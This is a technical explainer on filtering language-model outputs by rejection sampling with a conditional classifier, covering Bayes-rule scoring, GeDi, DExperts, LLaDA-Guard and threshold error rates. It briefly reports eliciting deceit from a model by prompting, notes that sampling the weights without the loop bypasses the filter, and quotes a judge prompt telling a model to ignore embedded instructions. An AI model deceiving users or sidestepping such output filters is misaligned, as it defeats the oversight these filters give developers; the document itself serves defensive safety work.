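# Rejection sampling with a conditional classifier: filtering a language model's outputs, and the limits of the method

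## Base models, conditioning and the resampling loop

Rejection sampling with a conditional classifier is a way to keep an unwanted behaviour, such as insults or deceit, out of a language model's output without retraining the model. The system generates a complete output, measures how strongly it resembles text that shows the behaviour, and generates another if the resemblance is too strong. The classifier is called conditional because it is itself a language model, conditioned on the behaviour by a prompt, a training tag or some fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole combination. Several groups have run the resampling loop with an ordinary, separately trained classifier, and others have used conditioned models to classify text or to steer it token by token. The evidence therefore comes from related methods, and how far a result applies here depends on which method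 it tested.

### How a base model assigns a probability to a text

A base model is a language model whose only training was to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these steps:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

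If a three-token text has step probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, its probability is the product, 0.01. For real texts this product is tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) expresses the log-probability of a document as a sum over its tokens. If there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it, but the formulas below omit the prompt for readability.

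To generate text from these probabilities, the program picks the first token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it, uses the model to compute the next set of probabilities, and repeats until it picks an end marker. The three-token text above would appear about once in a hundred runs. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens at each step. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) uses nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability and rescales their probabilities. In such a system, p means the distribution the sampler draws from after this trimming.

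A base model does not favour good text over bad. Manning's *How do we constrain the behavior of LLMs?*, a textbook chapter, describes base models as only continuing text, which can produce off-topic or undesirable content. Internet text contains falsehoods, abuse, private data and buggy code, so a model that imitates it well will sometimes produce them too. The base rate is the share of the model's outputs to a given prompt that show the unwanted behaviour.

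### Conditioning

Putting text in front of the output changes every factor in the product, because each prediction depends on all the text before it. The model's weights stay the same. Small shifts compound, so a prefix that makes each of a hundred tokens 5% more likely makes the whole text about 130 times more likely.

The prefix can be an ordinary prompt. For example, the forum post *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* reports that ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, an assistant rather than a base model, placed the Eiffel Tower in Antarctica when asked to lie about its location. For a base model, the post suggests prompts that deceitful behaviour is likely to follow on the internet or in fiction.

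A tag is a more deliberate form of conditioning. Korbak and colleagues scored every sentence or line of code in their training data, put a "good" tag before the segments that scored well and a "bad" tag before the rest, and trained small models (124 million parameters) on the result. They then sampled after the "good" tag. The samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model with standard training. The "bad" tag also works, at least roughly. In a comment under the forum post *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, one of the experimenters reports that the models tend to write toxic text after it. According to the same comment, only about the safest 5% of the text had received the "good" tag, so the "bad" tag must have covered a great deal of harmless writing.

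*Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead inserts a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, in an amount equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never uses it in safe text. In all of these cases, the conditioned model that the method needs is a language model made to predict text that shows the unwanted behaviour.

### The loop

The method needs a threshold, a budget of draws and a fallback, which is whatever the system returns when no draw passes. It then runs as follows:

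1. Draw one complete candidate from the base model for the prompt.
2. Compute the candidate's behaviour score, the log of the ratio between its probability under the conditioned model and its probability under a reference model. Higher means more like the unwanted behaviour.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, return the candidate and stop.
4. If the score is above the threshold, discard the candidate and go back to step 1 with the same prompt, as long as the budget allows.
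5. When the budget runs out, return the fallback.

The base model receives no information about discarded candidates, so each new candidate is a fresh draw from the same distribution.

Published loops differ mostly in what they do when no sample passes. Welbl and colleagues filtered with a separately trained toxicity classifier and accepted any sample that scored below 0.01. If none of four samples passed, they returned the one with the lowest toxicity score. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, filtered story continuations for physical injury, also with a separately trained classifier. They allowed 100 attempts, and in their quality comparisons they counted a prompt on which all 100 failed as a loss for the filtered system. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies the idea to single steps of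 a chain of reasoning. The generator and the judge share one network, with an extra trained component that is active only during scoring. The program tries up to a fixed number of candidates for each step, keeps the best if none passes, and caps the number of rejections over the whole episode.

If every sample fails the filter, returning the highest-scoring one lets the system output a text that its own filter rejected. Returning a fixed refusal message prevents this.

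Other papers use methods similar to step 2. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) classifies answers using a log-likelihood ratio from a base model, without task-specific training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) ranks candidate answers by the likelihood ratio between two models fine-tuned from the same base, one on correct answers and the other on incorrect answers.

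### From von Neumann's rule to a yes-or-no filter

Rejection sampling produces draws from a target distribution q using draws from another distribution p, the proposal. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), which uses the method inside a training procedure, traces it to von Neumann in 1951. Given a number M that q(y)/p(y) never exceeds, the sampler draws y from p, accepts it with probability q(y) / (M × p(y)), and otherwise starts again. The chance of drawing a particular y and then accepting it is p(y) × q(y) / (M × p(y)), which is q(y)/M. Accepted draws therefore follow q exactly, and adding up q(y)/M over all y gives an overall acceptance rate of 1/M. The method works only if p gives some probability to everything that q can produce.

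In the loop above there is no coin toss, since a candidate either passes or fails. This is the special case in which the target is the base distribution cut down to the accepted outputs and rescaled so that it adds up to one:

q(y) = p(y)/Z if the filter accepts y, and q(y) = 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability that the base model gives to accepted outputs, which is also the acceptance rate. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is 1/Z for every accepted text and zero for every rejected one, so M = 1/Z is large enough. With this M, the acceptance probability in von Neumann's rule is always one or zero, so the loop can run without knowing Z.

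A made-up example with four possible outputs shows the effect:

| Output | Probability in the base model | Filter | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | accepts | 0.500 |
| B | 0.20 | rejects | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | accepts | 0.375 |
| D | 0.10 | accepts | 0.125 |

Z is 0.8. Output A was four times as likely as D before the filter and is still four times as likely after it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, consider keeping these relative odds a clear advantage of using the filtered distribution as a target. The filter preserves what the model has learned about the relative likelihood of acceptable texts. For example, if the base model makes the statement that people first cultivated potatoes in South America 100 times as likely as the same statement about Africa, and both pass the filter, the ratio remains 100.

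The main argument for the filtered distribution q is that no other distribution obeying the filter is closer to the base model p. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p, the average log-ratio of a distribution's probabilities to p's, taken over texts drawn from that distribution. Every accepted text is 1/Z times as likely under q as under p, where Z is the probability that p produces an accepted text, so q's divergence from p is −log Z. For any other distribution r that never produces a rejected text, the divergence from p is −log Z plus the divergence of r from q. Divergence is never negative, so r can't be closer to p than q is.

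Both results concern accepted outputs, which may not be good. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a filter that misjudges texts will let undesirable ones through, even if every output satisfies the filter. The result is exact only with an unlimited sampling budget, because fallback outputs do not follow q.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) instead defines a target that keeps only outputs with a reward *below* a threshold, to find a model's bad outputs and train against them. Exact sampling from that target is generally intractable, so the paper uses a learned proposal. If bad outputs are rare, rejection sampling needs many samples to find one but few to avoid one, so it is better suited to filtering them out.

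### Methods with similar names or aims

**Best-of-n selection** draws a fixed number of candidates and returns the one with the best (lowest) score. It has no threshold, so it always generates all n candidates and returns one even if they are all bad. It also favours lower scores among texts that a threshold would treat alike. In the distribution Welbl and colleagues derive, each text's base probability is multiplied by the chance that the other n − 1 draws all score worse. With four draws, a text with a median score gets a weight of 0.5³, one eighth that of the lowest-scoring text. A threshold filter that accepted both texts would leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

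Many practitioners use "rejection sampling" to mean **rejection sampling for fine-tuning**. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version that generates several completions for each prompt, ranks them with a reward model and fine-tunes the original model on the top ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists "rejection sampling finetuning" as another name for reward-ranked fine-tuning, which learns from best-of-n outputs. The method selects outputs before deployment and uses them to update the model's weights.

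Training the filtered distribution into the model this way cannot fully replace the loop, for two reasons that Kim and colleagues give. First, standard fine-tuning never pushes a token's probability to exactly zero, so every text that was possible stays possible. Second, in some cases no efficient token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution, if the standard conjecture P ≠ NP holds. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that checks the solution. An efficient model that wrote only solvable puzzles with correct solutions, in the right proportions, could be used to determine quickly whether any given puzzle has a solution, which is impossible if the conjecture holds. Training can still approximate the filtered distribution, but the guarantee has to come from a check at the time of use.

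A blocking classifier checks one output. If the output fails, the user sees a refusal or nothing. This is the resampling loop with a budget of one draw and a refusal as the fallback. In the example above, output B's probability of 0.20 would go to the refusal message, whereas the resampling loop redistributes it among A, C and D.

**Decoding methods that change token probabilities** act while the model is generating text. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post, proposes setting the probability of the "bad" tag to zero at every step in a model trained with tags. Plug-and-Play Language Models, one of the methods Welbl and colleagues test, shift the model's internal state to reduce predicted toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* describes Safe Beam Search, which steers away from continuations likely to produce the warning token. *When Should We Introduce Safety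 Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same search and notes that its results are deterministic, unlike those of a random resampling loop.

These methods avoid wasted drafts, but they do not in general produce the filtered distribution. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) treats token masking as an approximation and whole-text rejection as the most straightforward way to sample from the real target. The results differ because masking does not account for how likely an opening is to lead to a forbidden word later. Suppose half of a model's texts open with a sentence about mosquitoes, 90% of those go on to mention malaria, and none of the other half do. If "malaria" is forbidden, masking the word leaves the mosquito opening at 50% and makes the model choose a different word wherever "malaria" would have appeared. Filtering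 whole texts keeps 5% of the total from the mosquito half and 50% from the other, so the mosquito opening falls to about 9% of what remains.

### What "post-hoc" means

The method is applied after the generator has been trained. *Controlling Large Language Models*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates controls on a finished model's prompts and outputs from editing the training data and from the two kinds of further training it covers. Ziegler and colleagues likewise start with a capable story generator and train only the classifier. In the conditional version, a developer may fine-tune a second copy of the model to serve as the conditioned model, but the generator's own weights do not change.

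Rejection sampling leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so changing the filter's threshold requires no retraining. But every rejected text also keeps its original probability under the generator, so anyone who can sample from the weights without the loop will see the unwanted behaviour at its base rate.

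## Turning a conditioned model into a classifier

The behaviour score in the resampling loop is a rearrangement of Bayes' rule. Let b stand for the behaviour, x for the prompt and y for a finished candidate. The probability that the candidate shows the behaviour is

P(b | x, y) = P(b | x) × p(y | x, b) / p(y | x)

The first factor, P(b | x), is the base rate for the prompt. The conditioned model estimates p(y | x, b), the probability of this text among outputs that show the behaviour. The base model supplies p(y | x), the probability of the text among all outputs. In logarithms the rule becomes a sum:

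log P(b | x, y) = log P(b | x) + [log p(y | x, b) − log p(y | x)]

The part in brackets is the behaviour score with the base model as reference. It measures how much reading the candidate should raise or lower the estimate. A score of zero leaves the estimate at the base rate, and a score of 0.69 (the natural log of 2) doubles it. The base rate is needed to convert a score into a probability, but not to run the filter, which only compares the score with a threshold.

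### A worked example

Suppose 2% of a base model's replies to some prompt are insults, and the candidate reply is "You are a complete fool". The log-probabilities below are invented. Each model's log-probability for a reply is a sum over the reply's tokens, so the score is too. After each token, the running total gives an estimate of the chance that the full reply will be an insult.

| Token | Base model | Conditioned model | Difference | Estimate so far |
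|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −3.0 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| are | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 6% |
| a | −1.8 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 7% |
| complete | −5.0 | −4.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| fool | −6.0 | −4.9 | 1.1 | 54% |
| Whole text | −17.0 | −13.7 | 3.3 | 54% |

The score is 3.3, so the text is about 27 times as likely under the conditioned model as under the base model, and the estimate rises from 2% to 54%. Any reader would call the sentence an insult, so with perfect models the estimate would be close to 100% and the ratio close to 50.

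The program should compute both columns from the models' full probabilities, before any trimming of unlikely tokens. A trimmed token has a probability of zero, so a single one would make the score infinite or undefined. The base rate in the formula is then that of the untrimmed model.

### Why the filter needs a ratio

A simpler filter that rejected any text with a high probability under the conditioned model would mostly reject short, bland replies. Suppose the three-token reply "I don't know" has a log-probability of −6.0 under the conditioned model and −5.2 under the base model. The conditioned model makes this reply about 2,200 times as likely as the insult, because rude people also say "I don't know" and because the reply has only three words, all common, while the insult has five, two of them rare. The ratio of the two models' probabilities ranks the two texts correctly. The reply's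 log-ratio is −0.8, which lowers the estimate from 2% to 0.9%.

*From BERT to LLMs* (2025), a study of how language models choose Chinese measure words, lists word frequency and output length as known confounders of log-probability. *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) describes how equally good wordings, such as "frameworks like" and "frameworks such as", share the available probability, so each looks less likely than it would alone. These confounders affect the conditioned model and the reference in much the same way, so they mostly cancel in the ratio.

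### Choosing the reference, and a limit on the score

The reference can be the unconditioned base model or a model conditioned on the behaviour's absence. Every output either shows the behaviour or does not, so with the prompt omitted and π for the base rate,

p(y) = π × p(y | b) + (1 − π) × p(y | not b)

The last term cannot be negative, so p(y) is at least π × p(y | b). Dividing both sides by π × p(y) gives

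p(y | b) / p(y) ≤ 1/π

The ratio against the unconditioned model therefore never exceeds one over the base rate. For a base rate of 2%, the largest possible ratio is 50 and the largest possible score is 3.9. This maximum varies with the prompt, so a fixed threshold can affect prompts differently.

Scores from real pairs of models can exceed this limit. If the conditioned model had given the insult a log-probability of −12.0, the score would be 5.0, the ratio 148, and Bayes' rule would return a probability of 297%. For the sum above to hold, p(y | not b) would have to be negative. If the base rate is right, the two models are inconsistent, because no way of dividing the base model's outputs into insults and other texts could produce this conditioned model. Models can also be inconsistent when their scores stay within the limit. A developer can easily cause such a mismatch by fine-tuning on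 insults from one website, which gives a model of that website's insults, or by filling a prompt with vicious examples, which gives a model of unusually vicious insults. The scores may still rank candidates well, but they no longer convert into probabilities.

With the absence of the behaviour as the reference, Bayes' rule takes its odds form:

P(b | y) / P(not b | y) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(y | b) / p(y | not b)]

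This ratio has no upper limit. If all three distributions are consistent, a ratio of S against the absence model corresponds to a ratio of S / (1 − π + πS) against the unconditioned model. The second ratio always rises with the first, so for any one prompt both ratios rank the candidates in the same order, and every threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. In the example, the ratio of 58 against the absence model corresponds to 27 against the base model.

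*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety filter on the absence form and cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma to justify it. If the two probabilities are the true ones, no other test catches more of the behaviour at the same false rejection rate. For any single prompt, the unconditioned reference gives the same ranking, so the result applies to it too.

With imperfect models the choice matters, because an absence model can cancel biases unrelated to the behaviour. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) shows this with models fine-tuned on positive and negative film reviews. When these models continued the openings of book chapters, human raters mistook between 55% and 65% of the results for film reviews. When the researchers instead used only the contrast between the positive and negative versions to steer a larger model, GPT-2 XL, the share fell to between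 2% and 16%, compared with 3% for GPT-2 XL alone. Both versions raise the probability of words like "cinematic", so this bias cancels in their ratio. It would remain if the reference were an unconditioned model, and a filter for negativity would then also reject texts for resembling film reviews. The drawback of an absence model is that the developer must find prompts or training texts that represent everything acceptable.

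### Three ways to condition the model

Conditioning a model with a prompt or a set of examples requires no training. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction in Language Models*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) had a model complete "I thought the movie was". Without added context, 20% of 100 completions were negative. With a context that primed the model for negativity, 92% were. When they combined that context with one about cats, the negative share fell to 65%. Prompt content unrelated to the behaviour can therefore weaken the conditioning, and can also raise the scores of harmless texts on the same subject.

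**Tags learnt in training** build the condition into the model. CTRL, a 2019 language model, was trained with a control code at the start of every text, usually naming the text's source. Krause and colleagues report that its developers also used it as a classifier, applying Bayes' rule to estimate which source a text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a more recent model trained with documents' web addresses as tags. Its samples were less toxic on average when they followed the address of English Wikipedia than when no address was given. A developer could condition on a site where the behaviour is common, but the model would then also predict that site's topics and formatting.

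The quality tags used in conditional training, the method of Korbak and colleagues, are closer to what a behaviour filter needs. Sampling after the "good" tag reduced undesirable content even on prompts chosen to provoke it, but a filter needs to condition on the "bad" tag. In the toxicity experiment, that tag covered about 95% of the training text. By the limit above, a text typical of the training data could be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely after the "bad" tag as without a tag, so almost every score would be close to zero. Comparing the text's likelihood after "bad" with its likelihood after "good" would be far more informative.

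Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022) argue in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* that a single tag in front of a text controls generation poorly. If a tag barely changes a model's predictions, the conditioned and unconditioned probabilities are nearly equal, and the score carries little information.

**Fine-tuning on examples** changes the predictions more strongly. DExperts, a 2021 method that Kwak and colleagues describe, trains one copy of a language model (the anti-expert) only on toxic text and another (the expert) only on non-toxic text. During generation, it shifts the base model's predictions towards the expert's and away from the anti-expert's. In a conditional classifier, the anti-expert would be the conditioned model and the expert would be the reference. Kwak and colleagues object to the memory that DExperts' extra models take up.

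*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes DetoxiGen, a method that avoids most of that overhead. It leaves GPT-2 large unchanged and trains only 100 artificial tokens placed in front of the text, using about 160,000 comments that most annotators had labelled toxic. The unconditioned model serves as the reference, so the method needs no non-toxic examples. At each step, it subtracts the toxic version's token probabilities from the base model's, multiplies the difference by five, and adds the result to the base model's probabilities. The researchers tested several methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations for each. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

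| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| DetoxiGen | 11.5% | 27.54 |

DetoxiGen's output was only slightly less toxic than that of DExperts, and DetoxiGen's developers ran the comparison. Still, the unconditioned reference compared well with two methods that contrast toxic with non-toxic text. The experiment tested token-by-token steering rather than filtering. Steering a text slightly away from the style of internet comments does it little harm, but a filter that penalises the same style would discard acceptable candidates.

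Niu and colleagues also paired models of different sizes, and steering worked best when the generator and the toxic version had the same underlying network. This suggests building both terms of the ratio from one model, so that the condition is the only difference between them.

### GeDi

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", uses one conditioned language model as a classifier to steer another. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, on labelled texts. Each text began with one of two control codes, a desired code such as "non-toxic" or its opposite, the anti-control code. The resulting guide steered GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, in this way:

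1. The guide reads the text so far twice in parallel, once after each code. Each reading produces a probability for every possible next token.
2. For each possible next token, the program multiplies these by the probabilities of the earlier tokens, which it has already computed. This gives the probability of the extended text under each code.
3. Bayes' rule turns the pair into the probability that the extended text belongs to the desired class. With c for the desired code and c̄ for the other, P(c | y₁…yₜ) = P(c) × p(y₁…yₜ | c) / [P(c) × p(y₁…yₜ | c) + P(c̄) × p(y₁…yₜ | c̄)].
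4. The program raises this class probability to a power greater than one, multiplies it by GPT-2 XL's own probability for the token, and rescales the results to add up to one.
5. It removes the tokens with the lowest class probabilities, while keeping a minimum share of the total and any token whose class probability is high enough.

An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for every possible next token, or roughly 10,000 times as much computation for a vocabulary of 20,000 or more. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with Plug-and-Play Language Models. A filter on complete texts gains little from this shortcut because it classifies each candidate only once.

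The researchers trained the guide both to predict labelled text after the correct code and to choose the correct code with the Bayes formula. They added the second goal because generative classifiers tend to do worse than discriminative ones when training data is plentiful. In a test on news topics, text from a guide trained only to predict matched the requested topic 61% of the time, according to a separate classifier. Giving the classification goal a 20% weight raised this to 74%. The combined training also made the guide worse at predicting text.

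For the toxicity test, the researchers trained the guide on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic online comments. As prompts, they used the openings of other toxic comments, keeping only those that a toxicity classifier was less certain about. They wanted prompts that could provoke aggression without being openly toxic. Human raters scored 100 outputs per model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3, and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

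| Model | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| With GeDi, combined training | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| With GeDi, trained only to predict | 1.13 | 3.25 |

The lowest possible toxicity score is 1, so GeDi removed 62% of the toxicity above that minimum with combined training and 71% without it. The models always chose the most probable token after steering, with a penalty for repetition. In Niu and colleagues' test, which used random sampling, GeDi more than doubled the perplexity of GPT-2 large. GeDi's good quality scores may therefore depend on how it chooses tokens.

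These results all concern steering, but the formula in step 3 also works on a complete text. Krause and colleagues use it that way during training to compute the classification error. Applied to finished candidates with the toxic class as the target, the formula is a conditional classifier whose reference is the absence of the behaviour.

### Contexts in place of a second model

Wingate and colleagues removed GeDi's need for a separately trained guide. They put two contexts in front of the same text and ran one language model on both. The positive context consists of polite sentences, and the negative one contains racist, sexist and vulgar snippets. The classifier's score for a possible next token is the token's probability after the positive context, divided by the sum of its probabilities after both. Generating each token takes three passes through the model, one with each context and one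 for the ordinary prediction.

Unlike GeDi's formula, this one uses only the newest token's probability, so evidence from earlier tokens does not accumulate. A filter would have to sum the log-ratios over the whole candidate. With that change, the method is a conditional classifier that needs no training and no labelled data beyond the snippets.

A context that covers many kinds of toxicity is long, and the model has to process it every time. Wingate and colleagues therefore trained short sequences of artificial tokens to have the same effect on the model's predictions as the full context. Training took one to four GPU-hours per context. They found that stronger compression reduced toxicity more, and that even a single artificial token worked. In their other experiments, compression removed specific details before general themes. The subjects and names in the example snippets may distract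 from the general pattern of toxicity, and compression may help by discarding them.

### Length normalisation

The two probabilities in the ratio cover the same tokens, so most of the effect of length cancels, but small per-token differences can still add up. Suppose a harmless, chatty reply is slightly more likely under the conditioned model, and each token adds 0.02 to the score. After 500 tokens the score is 10, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000.

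Length normalisation divides the score by the number of tokens. The chatty reply then scores 0.02, while the five-token insult from the worked example scores 0.66. But if 95 neutral tokens follow that insult, the normalised score of the whole text is 0.033, barely above the chatty reply's, while the unnormalised score is still 3.3. Normalisation makes false rejection of long harmless texts less likely, but it also makes it easier for a brief offence in a long text to pass.

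GeDi raises the text's probability under each class to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale learnt in training. In logarithms, this multiplies the average score per token by α. Krause and colleagues found that this made steering more robust for texts of varying length. Lek and colleagues instead use the sum of the token scores, which they estimate by scoring a sample of the tokens and scaling the result up to the full length.

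Once the score is normalised by length, Bayes' rule no longer gives the right probability from it, even with perfect models. The upper limit on the score against the unconditioned model also changes, to log(1/π)/n for a text of n tokens, so it shrinks as the text grows. A developer worried about single offensive sentences could normalise within each sentence and use the highest score, but more sentences would then mean more chances of a false alarm.

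### Generative and discriminative classifiers

A conditional classifier is a generative classifier. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) defines a generative classifier as one that models the text that goes with each label and derives the label through Bayes' rule, and a discriminative classifier as one that estimates the label's probability directly from the text. A generative classifier has to model every token, which should make it less likely to rely on a few telltale words, but it also uses some of its capacity to model features of the text that are unrelated to the label.

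*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on nine datasets, including one of hate speech, with training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full data. Among models with 12 layers, a left-to-right generative classifier beat a discriminative one when examples were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. Among models with a single layer, only the discriminative classifier improved with more data. The generative classifier was also more sensitive to damaged text. With the 12-layer models and the full data, deleting 38% of the tokens cut its accuracy measure by a tenth, while the same drop in the discriminative classifier required deleting 51%.

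All of these models started from random weights. A base model starts with far more knowledge of language, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a base model would classify. But it supports the generative approach for large models with few labelled examples, which is when a developer would most want a conditional classifier.

Lek and colleagues' filter, LLaDA-Guard, starts from a pretrained model with eight billion parameters. The model fills in hidden words from the context on both sides, so it cannot compute a text's exact probability. Instead, the filter hides random parts of the text and measures how well the model restores them under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". The filter's score is the difference between the two results. The researchers fine-tuned the filter on 40,000 labelled examples and compared it with filters that predict a single verdict word.

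LLaDA-Guard roughly tied with the best verdict-word filters in overall accuracy. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 84.9, against 84.8 for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard was better at ranking texts by risk. LLaDA-Guard had a clearer advantage over both on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing mosquitoes. It classified 88% of these correctly, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 80% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 reached 95% on those prompts but did worse on the other benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard's stated probabilities also matched its accuracy more closely than Qwen3Guard's did.

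The prompt improperly changed LLaDA-Guard's verdict on a response in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for WildGuard. A resampling filter compares candidates for one prompt, so it benefits from a score that depends on the candidate. But these filters differ in their underlying models and training data as well as their scoring rules, so the main comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generative score. LLaDA-Guard also learnt directly to separate safe from unsafe text, much like GeDi's guide but unlike a base model that is only prompted.

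### Asking the model, or training a separate classifier

A developer can also ask a language model whether a text shows the behaviour. A typical prompt in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists six categories of toxic comment, tells the model to ignore any instructions inside the comment, and requires a single digit, 0 or 1. The result depends on the probability of one token after the text. This method works only if the model can follow instructions and apply the definition. A conditional classifier requires neither ability, because the model only has to predict the kind of text in question. It also doesn't ask the model a question that instructions inside the candidate could interfere with, although unusual wording can still lower the score.

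*From BERT to LLMs* cites earlier research which found that using a model's log-probabilities worked better than asking it directly on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or plausible. Recognising deceit or abuse is less like ordinary text prediction than those tasks are, so log-probabilities may not have the same advantage there.

A separately trained classifier needs labelled examples. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists several public toxicity classifiers, whose training data comes mostly from Wikipedia discussion pages, news comments and tweets. One of them, the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, was trained on nearly two million comments labelled by people. Such a classifier takes little compute to run, but detecting a new behaviour requires new labels.

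| Classifier | What the developer supplies | Computation per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, by prompt | A description or examples of the behaviour | One extra pass if the generator is the reference, two if the reference is an absence model |
| Conditional, by fine-tuning | Texts that show the behaviour, plus acceptable texts for an absence model | The same, after training |
| Direct question | A written definition and a model that follows instructions | One pass over the definition and the candidate |
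| Separately trained | Labelled examples of both kinds | One pass, often through a much smaller network |

Scoring a candidate takes a single extra pass only if the program saved the probabilities the generator computed while writing it. Each pass processes the whole candidate at once, so scoring is much faster than writing.

The conditional classifier may not need a model as large as the generator. Hammal and colleagues steer a large base model using the ratio between the probabilities from two versions of a small model, one trained to follow instructions and one not. On five reasoning benchmarks, a base model with 13 billion parameters averaged 34% accuracy, the small trained model 48%, and the steered large model 54%. If the same holds for unwanted behaviour, a small conditioned model and its unconditioned version could score a large generator's candidates, though the small model's base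 rate would limit how high the scores could go.

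## Setting the threshold, and what it lets through

The behaviour score ranks candidates, and the filter rejects those that score above the threshold. The filter makes two kinds of error at any threshold. The miss rate is the share of candidates showing the behaviour that the filter accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of acceptable candidates that it rejects. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false rejections.

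Rejecting an acceptable output does less harm when the program resamples than when it blocks. A blocking program returns a refusal, while a resampling program draws again and usually returns an acceptable answer a little later. An unacceptable output that the classifier misses reaches the user in either system. A developer who resamples can therefore set a stricter threshold than one who blocks.

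### Why a threshold on the ratio is the best rule

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from the previous section implies that rejecting the texts with the highest ratio of p(y | b) to p(y | not b) gives the fewest misses for any allowed false rejection rate, provided that both probabilities are the true ones. To see why, suppose the behaviour is insulting the user, and the classifier can tell apart four kinds of reply to some prompt. Each kind includes some insulting and some acceptable replies, because readers disagree about what counts as an insult.

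| Kind of reply | Share of insulting replies | Share of acceptable replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Sarcasm | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Blunt criticism | 15% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Plain answers | 5% | 70% | 0.07 |

Rejecting a kind of reply catches the insults in the second column but also causes the false rejections in the third. The ratio is the number of insults caught per false rejection, so the best rule rejects the kinds of reply with the highest ratios first and works down until it has used up its allowance of false rejections. Rejecting open abuse and sarcasm gives a false rejection rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. Rejecting open abuse and blunt criticism instead would raise these rates to 26% and 35%.

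With estimates from real models, a different score may do better. The lemma also doesn't guarantee that the best rule is good. If insulting and acceptable replies look much alike, every threshold has high error rates.

### From error rates to the residual rate

Write m for the miss rate and f for the false rejection rate, with π again for the base rate. Of all candidates, a share π × m show the behaviour and pass the filter, and a share (1 − π) × (1 − f) are acceptable and pass. These two shares add up to the acceptance rate Z. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted output shows the behaviour:

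residual odds = [π / (1 − π)] × [m / (1 − f)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, so the filter multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m/(1 − f). If both error rates are 5%, that factor is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

| Base rate | Acceptance rate | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 98% |

The same filter makes the behaviour very rare on the prompt in the first row but hardly affects it on the prompt in the last. Of 100,000 candidates for the last prompt, 99,900 show the behaviour. The filter accepts 4,995 of those, and 95 of the 100 that don't show it.

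The miss rate matters far more than the false rejection rate. With the miss rate unchanged, raising the false rejection rate from 5% to 50% would slightly less than double the residual odds. At a base rate of 90%, reducing the residual rate to 1% would require a miss rate of about one in 940.

The table uses the same error rates for every prompt, but they probably vary. A prompt that makes the behaviour very likely can also change what acceptable answers look like. If the user asks for a villain's speech, for example, even the harmless replies will contain threats, so the filter will be worse at separating them from the harmful ones.

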